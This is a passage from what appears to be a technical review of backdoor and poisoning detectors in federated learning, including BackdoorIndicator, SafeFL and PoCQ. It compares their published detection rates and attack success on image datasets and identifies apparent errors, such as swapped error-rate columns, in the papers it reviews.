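| 0.025 | 99.2% / 15.0% / 15.5% | 89.6% / 13.1% / 23.3% | 92.4% / 6.6% / 13.3% |
| 0.04 | 96.0% / 21.2% / 18.6% | 87.6% / 19.5% / 34.1% | 90.0% / 19.4% / 47.6% |
| 0.055 | 97.6% / 21.2% / 9.6% | 87.2% / 21.2% / 26.3% | 89.6% / 18.6% / 56.2% |

*Recall / false positive rate / attack success rate for BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, with a pixel trigger and an attack from round 1,200.*

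In the bottom right cell, BackdoorIndicator caught 89.6% of malicious updates, yet the backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images. At that recall, 26 malicious updates get through over 250 rounds. In each round where one got through, the server averaged it with about seven others.

The comparison methods did worse on this data, and none brought attack success below 59% at any of the four learning rates. But FLAME was the better defence in some settings with large steps. At a learning rate of 0.055 and α = 0.5, it caught 99.6% of malicious updates and attack success was 10.5%, compared with 26.3% under BackdoorIndicator. On CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.05, FLAME caught every malicious update however uneven the data was, while BackdoorIndicator caught 85% to 88%. Li and Dai suggest using BackdoorIndicator in place of FLAME's clustering step. A server could also run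 both filters, since they miss different attackers, but this would cause more false alarms.

Low recall did not always lead to high attack success. When a Neurotoxin attack with a blended trigger (a faint noise pattern over the whole image) started in round 400, recall was only 44.0%, but attack success was 26.1%, compared with 78.9% without a defence. Li and Dai argue that backdoors are harder to plant in a model that is still changing quickly, because honest updates conflict with them.

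That cannot be the whole explanation, because the undefended model was at the same stage of training. One result suggests that something besides filtering weakened the backdoor. The Chameleon attack arranges the model's internal features so that a backdoor lasts longer. When it used rare inputs from round 400, BackdoorIndicator's recall was 28.0% and its false positive rate 27.5%, so rejecting clients left the attacker's average share at about 10%. Attack success still fell from 40.6% to 11.8%. The indicator task itself may have helped, since about nine in ten indicator images carry a label other than the attacker's target, and the *Coward* experiment suggests that such training disrupts a backdoor. This remains a guess, because Li and Dai did not test planting the task without rejecting any clients, and attack success varies between runs.

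Li and Dai state that BackdoorIndicator had the lowest attack success in every CIFAR-10 setting, but their results contain three exceptions, all for attacks starting in round 400. One exception was Chameleon with the striped-wall trigger, where recall was 16.8% and the false positive rate was 24.6%, so filtering raised the attacker's share of the accepted updates. Attack success was 19.6%, about the same as without a defence, while FoolsGold reduced it to 10.2%.

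### Why honest models fail the test

Dao and colleagues measured even lower precision for BackdoorIndicator in 2025. One explanation, from Li, Gu and colleagues, is that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. Suppose an honest client has mostly pictures of dogs, and its model labels almost any unfamiliar image "dog". The model will then match the label on nearly all the indicator images that were randomly labeled "dog", and the server will reject it as backdoored.

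In their tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data, some honest models approached or passed the 95% threshold even when the server had not planted the indicator task. Planting it made the bias stronger and less predictable. Li and Dai's figures are consistent with this. At the lowest attacker learning rate, the false positive rate on EMNIST fell from 36.7% on the most uneven data to 21.3% on the most even, and on CIFAR-10 it halved.

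*Coward* reverses the test. The server plants a backdoor with its own trigger and a fixed target label, then rejects clients whose models have lost that backdoor. An honest model that favours one class is then less likely to look suspicious, while an attacker with a different target tends to overwrite the server's backdoor. Li, Gu and colleagues report a recall above 95% and a false positive rate below 10.5% on all three datasets. In the same tests, on strongly uneven data, BackdoorIndicator's recall was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on EMNIST, so its main problem there was false alarms. Li and Dai's experiment suggests that an attacker who happened to choose the server's target label would help the server's backdoor survive and could pass *Coward*'s test as honest.

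### Indicator data, server cost and other attacks

The server needs indicator images that differ from the clients' images, which it cannot see. Its choice of images affects the false positive rate more than recall. In repeated CIFAR-10 tests, assorted internet images gave 95.8% recall and a 19.0% false positive rate, while random noise gave 90.0% recall and a 41.3% false positive rate. With only 100 indicator images, about ten per label, recall was 96.6% and the false positive rate was 53.2%. With 200 images, the false positive rate fell to 23.5%. Li and Dai tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear what would serve as indicator data for a word predictor.

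The extra work for the server is modest. Li and Dai normally trained the indicator task for 200 steps per round, but ten steps gave a similar recall of 95.0%. The server must also run every returned model on all the indicator images, which is 8,000 predictions for ten clients.

An attacker who knows the method can first train on clean data to erase the indicator task and then plant the backdoor. This reduced recall to 53.0%, and attack success averaged 39.1%. Erasing the task requires a large change to the model, so Li and Dai added clipping, which raised recall to 75.3% and cut attack success to 9.9%. Clipping may have both preserved the indicator task and weakened the updates that still escaped detection.

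BackdoorIndicator offers little protection against untargeted poisoning. A client that sends random or reversed updates is likely to ruin the model's accuracy on the indicator task as well as on its main task, and the server treats low indicator accuracy as a sign that the client is honest.

Some backdoor attacks may also defeat BackdoorIndicator. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) retested it in *MARS*, a paper that presents a rival detector, on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients among 20 per round. With CIFAR-100 as indicator data, it caught 90% of updates from a simple attack that scales its updates, and attack success was 10.3%. Against CerP, which trains malicious updates to stay close to honest ones, it caught 47.5%, and attack success was 72.0%. Against 3DFed, it caught none, and attack success was 97.9%.

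Li and Dai predicted that BackdoorIndicator would catch CerP but did not test it. They did test 3DFed, and reported a recall of 98.3% and attack success of 6.7%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the constraints these attacks place on training prevent the backdoor from preserving the indicator task. But Li and Dai's version of 3DFed also had such a constraint, so this doesn't explain the contradiction. Wan and colleagues used more even data (α = 0.9 instead of 0.2), and the two groups may have implemented the attack differently.

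### Comparing how models tell inputs apart

If a server has some clean data similar to the clients' own, it can compare the models' behaviour without planting anything. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) run each client's model on 100 test examples per class. For every pair of examples, the server calculates the cosine distance between the model's two output vectors. The table of distances shows which inputs the model treats as similar. In a good model, the distance is usually small between two dogs and large between a dog and a truck. Zhang, Xue and colleagues call this table a representation of the model, though it uses only the final outputs, not the hidden layers.

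The server then compares the tables of each pair of clients a and b:

d(a, b) = 1 − correlation(Rₐ, R_b)

where Rₐ lists all the distances in client a's table. If two models separate the same inputs to the same relative degree, d is close to 0, even if one model's distances are all twice as large.

To find outliers, the server calculates each client's local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the client is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. A client in a dense group has a factor of about 1. If a client is typically 0.3 from its neighbours, and they are 0.1 from theirs, its factor is about 3. The server removes clients above a threshold, usually 1.5, and recalculates the factors for the rest, because several malicious clients can make one another look less isolated. If the remaining clients still differ too much, the server lowers the threshold and repeats the process.

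Zhang, Xue and colleagues tested the method on three image and two text datasets with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. On moderately uneven data (α = 0.9), the average miss rate was 0.6%, the false positive rate 1.6% and F1 0.97, compared with an F1 of 0.982 on IID data. In 30 tests without an attacker, the method flagged one honest client. When 40% of clients attacked continuously, attack success stayed below 5% on every dataset. Checking ten CIFAR-10 models took 5.6 seconds per round.

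These error rates are far lower than BackdoorIndicator's, but the tests were easier. The attacks on image models lasted about ten rounds instead of 250, and the data was never as uneven as in Li and Dai's main experiments. Malicious clients in the image tests trained for ten passes over their data, while honest clients trained for five. The extra training alone could make their outputs stand out, and no test included honest clients who trained longer. The comparison also left out FLAME and BackdoorIndicator.

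The method can detect more kinds of attack than BackdoorIndicator because it responds to any unusual behaviour on ordinary inputs. It found every client that relabelled the digit 1 as 7, with a false positive rate of 2.5% on uneven data. However, its test examples carry no trigger, so it can detect a backdoor only by its side effects on ordinary inputs, and a well-made backdoor barely changes how a model handles those. Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that an attacker who imitates honest behaviour closely enough to escape detection will plant only a negligible backdoor. They tested an attacker who kept its parameters close to honest ones and detected it every time, but they did not test one who trained its model to reproduce honest outputs on clean data.

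## SafeFL: detection and attack success across five datasets

SafeFL, which Dou and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to detect malicious clients when the server has no clean data for testing their models. It generates a small set of synthetic examples from the way the shared model changed in the first rounds of training. The server then measures each client model's loss, which grows as predictions get worse, on these examples and rejects clients whose loss stands out. The paper compares two versions of SafeFL with seven earlier detectors on five datasets. Several of its tables contain apparent errors, and one of these errors changes what the main results mean.

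### Making test data from past models

For the first 25 rounds (30 on STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), the server has no synthetic examples. It clusters the clients' models using k-means, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting shared model. It then looks for synthetic inputs X and labels Y that would reproduce the changes between the saved models, by minimising

‖ŵ − wₐ₊₁₅‖²

where wₐ is a saved model, wₐ₊₁₅ is the one from 15 rounds later, and ŵ is the result of training wₐ on X and Y for 15 steps.

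Suppose a model has a single parameter, which rose from 2.0 in round 3 to 2.6 in round 18. If 15 steps on the synthetic examples raise it only to 2.3, the squared error is 0.09, and the server adjusts the examples so that they raise the parameter further. The server repeats this with randomly chosen starting rounds, 5,000 times for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 times for Tiny-ImageNet, and ends up with 100 examples. The examples don't have to resemble the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models behave differently on them.

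All the starting models come from the first 10 to 15 rounds, so the examples reflect very early training, but on CIFAR-10 the server uses them until round 1,500. This seems to work, since malicious clients' losses were still clearly higher than honest clients' in round 750. Attackers who get into the largest cluster early are a greater risk, because their updates would influence both the saved models and the examples the server later uses to judge clients.

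### The median rule and the clustering rule

SafeFL-ML (for "median loss") accepts the clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives those with lower losses more weight in the average. SafeFL-CL (for "cluster loss") groups the losses using mean-shift, an algorithm that finds where values are dense, and accepts the clients in the largest group.

If five clients have losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, SafeFL-ML accepts the first three and rejects the last two. SafeFL-CL would probably put the first four in one group and reject only the last. The clustering version therefore has an advantage when fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

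Both rules can detect a backdoor only through side effects, because the synthetic examples contain no trigger. These side effects are larger when the attacker scales up its update.

An attacker could also try to pass the test. Malicious clients receive the same early shared models that the server saves, so they could generate similar synthetic examples and train their updates to have a low loss on them. Dou and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the defence and could see every client's model. On CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified 95% of clients correctly, and main-task accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% without an attack. But this attack was untargeted poisoning, so the result does not show how SafeFL would handle a backdoor trained to keep its loss on the synthetic examples low.

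### Seven earlier detectors and six attacks

Four of the seven earlier detectors are FLAME, DeepSight, FLDetector and BackdoorIndicator. The other three work as follows:

- FLTrust trains a model on a small clean dataset held by the server and accepts clients whose models point in broadly the same direction.
- FreqFed converts each model's parameters into frequencies, as one might do with a sound recording, and looks for malicious models there.
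- FedREDefense tries to reconstruct each client's model from a small distilled dataset and rejects clients whose models it cannot reproduce closely.

The experiments used 100 clients for CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10, 300 for FEMNIST and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet. By default, every client took part in every round, and 30% of clients were malicious and attacked each time. A flagged client was excluded only for that round. This rule also applied to FLDetector, although its original design removes flagged clients permanently and restarts training.

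Two of the six main attacks plant backdoors, one by scaling up malicious updates and the other (DBA) by splitting the trigger between clients. The Trim attack is untargeted and is designed to defeat servers that take the median of each parameter or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Two mixed attacks combine DBA with either Trim or scaling, with half of the malicious clients carrying out each part. The sixth is an untargeted attack by someone who knows the defence.

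### Checking the error rates

With 30% of clients malicious, the two error rates determine detection accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 0.7 × false positive rate − 0.3 × miss rate

As with the two results checked earlier, the published figures do not fit this equation as labelled, but they do if the false-positive and false-negative columns are swapped.

| Result | Published accuracy | Published false positive rate | Published false negative rate | Accuracy as labelled | Accuracy with columns swapped |
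|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector, Trim + DBA, STL-10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| FLTrust, scaling, FEMNIST | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| FLTrust, scaling, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| FreqFed, DBA, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

*Accuracies in the last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.*

With the columns swapped, all 90 results under the scaling and DBA attacks also match their published accuracy to within rounding. With the columns as labelled, they match only where the two error rates are close together.

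The paper's precision and recall figures suggest that the cause is a calculation in which "positive" means benign. The first row of the table has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00. A detector that accepts every client gets exactly these scores under that definition, because it finds all the benign clients and 70% of the clients it accepts are benign. A false positive is then a malicious client classified as benign, which is normally called a miss. The calculations were probably consistent, but the paper's written definitions treat malicious clients as the positives.

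The corrected reading is an inference, and the paper's discussion does not use it. Dou and colleagues cite the published false positive rates of DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator and FedREDefense under Trim + DBA on CIFAR-10 (0.45, 0.39 and 0.27) as evidence that these detectors reject many honest clients. On the corrected reading, these rates are the shares of attackers the detectors missed. The figures below use the corrected reading.

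### Results that the method cannot produce

SafeFL-ML's published detection accuracies are also inconsistent with its rule, which rejects half of the clients in every round, according to the paper. With 30 malicious clients among 100, the rule can at best reject all 30 and 20 honest ones, for an accuracy of 0.80. The published accuracies under the six attacks range from 0.89 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and some on other datasets reach 1.00. Without attackers, the limit is 0.50, but the published accuracies are between 0.92 and 0.99. The experiments must have used another rule or counted the rejections differently, so these numbers provide little evidence of how the median rule performs as described.

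Some results also appear to be copies of others. DeepSight has identical error rates under the Trim and scaling attacks on all five datasets, although Trim is untargeted and scaling plants a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attack success is the same under both mixed attacks for at least seven of the nine detectors, even where main-task accuracy differs greatly. With DeepSight, for example, attack success is 22% under both, while main-task accuracy is 49% under one and 80% under the other.

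Results are also duplicated in a test that varied the number of clients, where the two mixed attacks have identical results in 44 of 45 cases. For 100 clients under scaling + DBA, the test also contradicts the main table, with an accuracy of 0.81 for FLAME where the main table has 0.89. These duplicates affect particular comparisons and do not explain the swapped columns, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences anywhere in the paper.

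### Detection rates on the corrected reading

Averaging over the two single backdoor attacks and five datasets gives the following picture.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | False positive rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 94% | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| FLDetector | 88% | 12% | 77% | 39% |
| FLTrust | 71% | 16% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSight | 92% | 15% | 72% | 4% |
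| BackdoorIndicator | 94% | 10% | 81% | 7% |
| FreqFed | 81% | 19% | 64% | 15% |
| FedREDefense | 85% | 16% | 70% | 18% |
| SafeFL-ML | 97% | 4% | 92% | 5% |
| SafeFL-CL | 98% | 2% | 96% | 1% |

*Calculated from the 2025 results. Precision follows from the average error rates with 30% of clients malicious. DeepSight's figures include its possibly copied results for the scaling attack.*

SafeFL-CL had the best average in every column. It kept attack success at or below 6% under these two attacks, and main-task accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack.

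The older detectors also did much better in the SafeFL tests than in others. BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update under DBA on CIFAR-10 and rejected no honest ones, whereas Li and Dai, who developed it, reported an average false positive rate of 24% on that dataset. DeepSight also caught every malicious update in this setting, but in tests by Dao and colleagues it caught only 16.6% of malicious updates against a split trigger.

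Large groups of attackers who scale their updates should be easier for some detectors to find, but that does not explain BackdoorIndicator's low false positive rate. Dou and colleagues describe training in which each client takes just one step per round. An honest client would then have little opportunity to erase the server's indicator task, which should cause more false alarms. They don't say how they adapted the method to this setting.

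Against the untargeted Trim attack on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator's accuracy was 0.73, only slightly above the 0.70 from flagging no clients. This is consistent with its purpose, since it was designed to detect backdoors. SafeFL-CL reached 1.00 in the same test, because a model trained to perform badly also has a high loss on the synthetic examples.

### Missed updates and attack success

The corrected miss rates do not track attack success at all closely.

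| Run | Miss rate | False positive rate | Attacker's share after filtering | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, scaling, FEMNIST | 60% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| FLTrust, scaling, Tiny-ImageNet | 13% | 26% | 7% | 65% |
| FreqFed, DBA, Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 17% | 5% | 63% |
| FLDetector, Trim + DBA, STL-10 | 100% | 0% | 30% | 6% |

*The attacker's share is calculated from the corrected error rates.*

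On FEMNIST, FLTrust accepted an average of 54 malicious and 210 honest updates per round. On Tiny-ImageNet it accepted about 16 malicious and 207 honest updates, but the backdoor worked far more often. The attack was the same on both datasets, but the classification task, network and number of training rounds differed. FEMNIST has 62 classes of handwritten characters, and clients trained a small four-layer network for 1,000 rounds. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, and clients trained ResNet-20, a deeper network, for 2,000 rounds.

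The FEMNIST attack could work, since attack success was 68% when the server used a trimmed mean instead of a detector. FLTrust must therefore have weakened the attack in some way that the miss rate does not measure, unless one of the published figures is wrong.

On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same data, model and scaling attack, SafeFL-CL missed 10% of malicious updates, SafeFL-ML 12% and FLTrust 13%. Attack success was 4%, 5% and 65%, respectively. FLTrust rejected more honest clients, but this raised the attacker's share of accepted updates only to 7%, compared with 4% to 5% for the SafeFL versions. The miss rates are averages over all rounds, so 13% could mean that the server accepted updates from the same 16 of the 120 malicious clients in every round, or from all 120 in 260 of the 2,000 rounds and none in the rest. The paper does not say which happened, or how the server combined the accepted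 updates when it used the older detectors.

FreqFed's result on Tiny-ImageNet is also hard to interpret. FreqFed caught 90% of malicious updates, yet attack success was 63%, compared with 24% for the trimmed mean, which rejects no clients.

The FLDetector result is the least trustworthy of the four, so it is weak evidence that missed attackers can be harmless. FLDetector apparently accepted every client in every round, so if the server just averaged the updates, this run had no defence. Yet main-task accuracy was 50%, higher than the 45% FLDetector reached with no attackers. On the same data and under the same attack, FLTrust caught 78% of malicious updates and ended with a main-task accuracy of 29% and attack success of 39%. With a trimmed mean, main-task accuracy was 19%.

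It is hard to see why catching no attackers would protect the model better than catching most of them. FLDetector also caught 91% of malicious updates on STL-10 when the attackers used only Trim, and 88% when they used only DBA. The mixed attack may not have run properly, or one of the published numbers may be wrong.

The paper does not report attack success under plain averaging, which makes all four runs harder to judge. Low attack success could mean that the detector worked, that another part of the defence worked, or that the attack was weak. The paper also does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. The four runs show that attack success cannot be inferred from the miss rate alone, but they do not establish how many missed updates a model can tolerate.

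### Three newer backdoors

Dou and colleagues also tested three backdoor attacks that are harder to detect or remove. Two of them, Neurotoxin and IBA, were also used in the retests of DeepSight. The third is a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger to training images but leaves their correct labels unchanged.

The paper reports precision, recall and F1 for these attacks, again with benign clients as the positive class. On CIFAR-10, the F1 scores were 0.71 to 0.93 for the seven earlier detectors, 0.93 to 0.96 for SafeFL-ML and 0.98 to 1.00 for SafeFL-CL. These scores overstate how well the detectors work, because 70% of the clients are benign. A detector that flagged no clients would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.82. Six of the 21 F1 scores for the earlier detectors were below 0.82.

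The table below restates the CIFAR-10 results with malicious clients as the positive class. It uses the error rates because the published precision figures for these attacks only roughly match those rates.

| Detector | Neurotoxin | Attack success | IBA | Attack success | Clean-label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 74% / 73% / 0.73 | 35% | 56% / 77% / 0.65 | 25% | 69% / 87% / 0.77 | 19% |
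| FLDetector | 73% / 70% / 0.72 | 34% | 48% / 77% / 0.59 | 45% | 63% / 77% / 0.70 | 45% |
| FLTrust | 53% / 59% / 0.56 | 57% | 50% / 51% / 0.50 | 28% | 58% / 76% / 0.66 | 48% |
| DeepSight | 86% / 71% / 0.78 | 35% | 69% / 87% / 0.77 | 37% | 68% / 76% / 0.72 | 29% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 59% / 61% / 0.60 | 34% | 62% / 85% / 0.72 | 9% | 78% / 93% / 0.85 | 20% |
| FreqFed | 72% / 78% / 0.75 | 60% | 55% / 89% / 0.68 | 17% | 63% / 79% / 0.70 | 33% |
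| FedREDefense | 77% / 80% / 0.79 | 27% | 72% / 71% / 0.71 | 23% | 75% / 85% / 0.80 | 28% |
| SafeFL-ML | 88% / 85% / 0.86 | 4% | 76% / 96% / 0.85 | 7% | 87% / 95% / 0.91 | 7% |
| SafeFL-CL | 91% / 96% / 0.94 | 6% | 100% / 93% / 0.96 | 4% | 100% / 100% / 1.00 | 3% |

*Precision / recall / F1, calculated from the corrected 2025 error rates with 30% of clients malicious.*

The gap between SafeFL-CL and the rest is wider in the restated scores. For example, FLTrust's F1 against IBA falls from the published 0.76 to 0.50, because it missed nearly half of the attackers, and half of the clients it flagged were honest.

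Here too, attack success differed widely between detectors that missed similar shares of malicious updates. Against Neurotoxin, with the same data and number of attackers, FreqFed missed 22% of malicious updates and the backdoor worked on 60% of triggered images, while SafeFL-ML missed 15% and the backdoor worked on only 4%. BackdoorIndicator missed 39%, more than FreqFed, but its attack success was lower, at 34%.

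Across all five datasets, attack success against these three backdoors was at most 13% with SafeFL-ML and 11% with SafeFL-CL. The highest attack success with any detector was 80%, for FLTrust against IBA on Tiny-ImageNet, where FLTrust missed 39% of malicious updates.

### False alarms when nobody attacks

When no clients are malicious, detection accuracy is the share of honest clients that the server accepts. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy was 0.57 for FLAME and 0.65 for FLDetector, so they discarded 43% and 35% of honest updates for no benefit.

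FLAME's result follows from its clustering rule, which can reject almost half of the clients. It rejects a large share of clients however many are malicious, so more of its rejections are correct when there are more attackers. This is why its accuracy under the Trim attack rose from 0.62 when 10% of clients were malicious to 0.81 when 40% were. On FEMNIST, FLAME discarded 39% of honest updates, the same share that Dao and colleagues measured in rounds without an attacker.

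FLDetector has a test that should prevent these false alarms, since it accepts every client unless the suspicion scores form more than one group. It still rejected 35% of honest updates on average, and 48% on MNIST, which means the scores often split into groups even though all the clients were honest.

DeepSight and SafeFL-CL both accepted every honest client on CIFAR-10. DeepSight's false positive rate on FEMNIST was 7%, well below the 25.6% that Dao and colleagues found on that dataset. FLTrust rejected 18% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, even though it had clean data to compare clients with.

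It is unclear how much the false alarms harmed the model. Plain averaging reached a main-task accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% for FLDetector and 72% for FLAME. But DeepSight reached only 75% without rejecting any clients, so false alarms cannot explain its lower accuracy. FLAME's model was also more accurate when 30% of clients planted backdoors (78% to 79%) than when none did. Either accuracy varied by several points between runs or something besides the rejected updates affected it.

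### Fewer participants and more uneven data

FLDetector relies on each client's recent history, so it helps if every client participates in each round. When the server selected only 80% of clients per round, FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.96 to 0.75, and it stayed near 0.75 as the selection rate dropped to 20%. A detector that flagged no clients would have scored 0.70. Under DBA, FLDetector's accuracy fell only from 0.89 with full participation to 0.84 at 20% selection. SafeFL-CL doesn't need the history of individual clients, and its accuracy was at least 0.91 at every selection rate.

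Dou and colleagues also varied how unevenly they distributed the data, but they seem to have interpreted the scale in two opposite ways. They define q = 0.1 as IID data for ten classes and higher values as more uneven. FLDetector's accuracy under the Trim attack rose from 0.89 at q = 0.1 to 1.00 at q = 0.9, so by this definition it did better on uneven data. But they also write that uneven data makes FLDetector's predictions worse, and elsewhere they describe q = 0.1 as extremely uneven. Until it is clear which end of the scale is which, the experiment cannot show how uneven data affects FLDetector.

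A separate test avoids this ambiguity by giving each client images from only three CIFAR-10 classes. SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.99 across the six main attacks, while the seven earlier detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.92. Several of the earlier detectors' scores were close to or below 0.70, the accuracy a detector would get by flagging no clients.

### How much SafeFL depends on its settings

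SafeFL-CL's good results depend on the choice of clustering algorithms. It uses k-means on the early models and mean-shift on the losses, which together had an accuracy of at least 0.95 against every main attack on CIFAR-10. Under the Trim attack, accuracy fell to 0.70 with DBSCAN on the losses instead, and to 0.79 with mean-shift for both steps. The comparison used the same dataset and attacks as the main results, so a server facing a different attack might need a different combination.

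SafeFL-CL's accuracy under Trim + DBA was 0.72 with ten synthetic examples and 0.98 with 150. Saving more than 25 shared models brought little further improvement.

SafeFL adds some overhead and a privacy risk for the clients. It reportedly needs 8 to 22 gigabytes of extra storage on the server, more than the saved models and examples could take up. The published figure for MNIST is 7.96 gigabytes, but the network has fewer than 30,000 parameters, so 25 copies would take up about 3 megabytes. The published figure may include temporary memory for generating the examples.

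The privacy risk is that the server extracts training information from successive models, and the resulting examples might reveal something about clients' data. Dou and colleagues suggest that clients could add random noise to their models before sending them. At the highest noise level they tested on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL still classified 81% to 91% of clients correctly under the six attacks, but main-task accuracy was only 67% to 71%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the noise, which reduced the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack from 85% to 70%.

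## PoCQ: untargeted poisoning without a central server

SafeFL and most of the other detectors so far rely on a central server. Decentralised federated learning has no central server, so the participants, called peers, send their updates to one another, check them and combine the ones they accept. A group of hospitals might choose this arrangement so that no single organisation controls the model. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), short for Proof of Contribution Quality, presents a detector for this setting and tests it mainly against untargeted poisoning. Peers record their checks on a blockchain, a shared ledger that every peer holds and none can secretly alter.

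### How peers judge an update

Each peer publishes a hash of its update before revealing the update itself. The hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the peer changed the update, so a malicious peer cannot wait to see the round's honest updates and fit its own to them. Each peer also publishes the length of its update within each of the model's weight matrices, which hold the connection strengths between layers. The network in the experiments has about 1.66 million parameters in four matrices, so each peer publishes four lengths.

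A rule based on the ledger then assigns each update to between four and six other peers, called validators. A validator compares the update with the others it holds, including its own, in two tests. The first test compares lengths. For each matrix ℓ, the validator calculates

rₗ = length of the update in matrix ℓ / median length in matrix ℓ among the other updates

and flags the matrix if the ratio is above 2.5 or below 0.1. An update fails if at least two of its four matrices are flagged. One flagged matrix is not enough, because an honest peer with unusual data may differ from the others in a single matrix.

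The second test compares directions. The validator takes the median of each parameter across the other updates and calculates the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between this median and the update being tested. The update fails if the similarity is below −0.1. Reversing the sign of every parameter does not change an update's length, so only this test can detect it. An honest update with a similarity of 0.2 would have a similarity of −0.2 after the reversal and fail. But an update at right angles to the median and 2.4 times the usual length would pass both tests.

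Validators' votes count in proportion to their reputation, and the peers accept an update if it wins more than half of the weighted vote. Reputation starts at 0.5. After a warm-up of five rounds, it changes in each round to

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation ± 0.1

with a plus sign if the peers accepted the update and a minus sign if they rejected it. Three rejections in a row take a new peer from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and 0.094. Below 0.1, the peer is suspended for five rounds, and each further suspension lasts twice as long as the last.

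Validators can also lie. Any peer can rerun the first test and expose a false vote because the lengths are public. The second test requires the updates themselves, so a validator has to disclose them if the rejected peer challenges its vote. When 3, 6 or 9 of 20 peers voted against every update, PoCQ removed all of those peers and no honest ones.

### VBFL and LBFL

Abed and colleagues compare PoCQ with two older blockchain methods that judge an update by the accuracy of the resulting model. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, VBFL. Each validator trains the shared model for one pass over its own data and measures its accuracy. If the received model's accuracy is more than 8 percentage points lower, the validator votes against it. Chen, Asif and colleagues chose this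 threshold using logs that showed which peers were malicious, information a real validator would not have.

LBFL, from 2024, has a committee of validators and also uses one pass of training as a reference. Its scores depend partly on how much data a peer has and how long it trained, but peers report both figures themselves.

VBFL's original test used evenly distributed MNIST data and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every parameter. The noise in the main PoCQ comparison is 250 times weaker, at 0.004. Abed and colleagues may also have tested a different version of VBFL. They attribute one of its failures to validators retraining the received model, which repairs the noise, but validators in the 2021 algorithm test the received model without retraining it.

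### Detection on non-IID data

The experiments used PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes, divided unevenly among 20 peers (α = 0.5). Four peers were malicious, and training lasted 50 rounds. There were five attacks:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number to every parameter of the update.
- Sign flipping reverses the update.
- Min-Max moves the update as far as possible from the honest ones without making it further from any of them than they are from one another.
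- Fang optimises the update against an assumed rule for combining updates.
- LIE, short for "a little is enough", starts from the average honest update and shifts each parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation among honest peers.

For example, if honest changes to one parameter average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a LIE attacker might send 0.05, which is similar to what many honest peers will have sent.

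| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.0% / 0.3% / 98.9% | 51.1% / 4.9% / 76.3% | 91.8% / 77.3% / 29.4% |
| Sign flipping | 91.0% / 0% / 100% | 68.6% / 7.8% / 72.7% | 92.3% / 79.1% / 28.9% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% / 0.7% / 62.5% | 25.0% / 7.8% / 46.5% | 96.4% / 77.8% / 30.6% |
| Fang | 7.5% / 4.6% / 29.0% | 0% / 10.1% / 0% | 0% / 75.8% / 0% |
| LIE | 0% / 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 7.8% / 0% | 7.7% / 72.6% / 1.7% |
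| Average | 39.3% / 1.1% / 58.1% | 28.9% / 7.7% / 39.1% | 57.6% / 76.5% / 18.1% |

*Recall / false positive rate / precision on non-IID data, from Abed and colleagues (2026). An update counts as flagged if the peers rejected it or had suspended its sender.*

PoCQ caught nearly all the crude attacks but almost none of those designed to resemble honest updates. LIE updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.692 to the median direction, compared with 0.226 for honest updates in the same runs. They were closer to the median because they started from the honest average, whereas each honest update reflected one peer's uneven data. Recall was still low on IID data, at 2% for LIE and 6% for Min-Max.

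Abed and colleagues let the attackers who used Min-Max, Fang and LIE see every honest update in the round, which PoCQ is designed to prevent. Real attackers would have to estimate the honest average, so these three attacks might be easier to detect in practice.

PoCQ's 62.5% precision against Min-Max is also less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only about 16 flagged updates. Over 50 rounds, the four attackers sent 200 updates and the honest peers sent 800. The rates imply that PoCQ flagged about 10 of the malicious updates and 6 of the honest ones.

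### High recall from flagging almost everyone

LBFL had the highest average recall, at 57.6%, but it flagged 76.5% of honest updates. Flagging the same share of all updates at random would have caught more of the malicious ones. LBFL's average precision of 18.1% was also slightly below the 20% expected from random flagging with four attackers among 20 peers.

The average combines two patterns. Against Gaussian noise, sign flipping and Min-Max, LBFL flagged malicious updates more often than honest ones by 13 to 19 percentage points, so it had some ability to tell peers apart, but much less than a recall above 90% suggests. Against Fang and LIE, it flagged most honest updates and hardly any malicious ones. If all 20 peers sent an update in each round, the attackers' share of accepted updates under Fang rose from 20% to about 51%.

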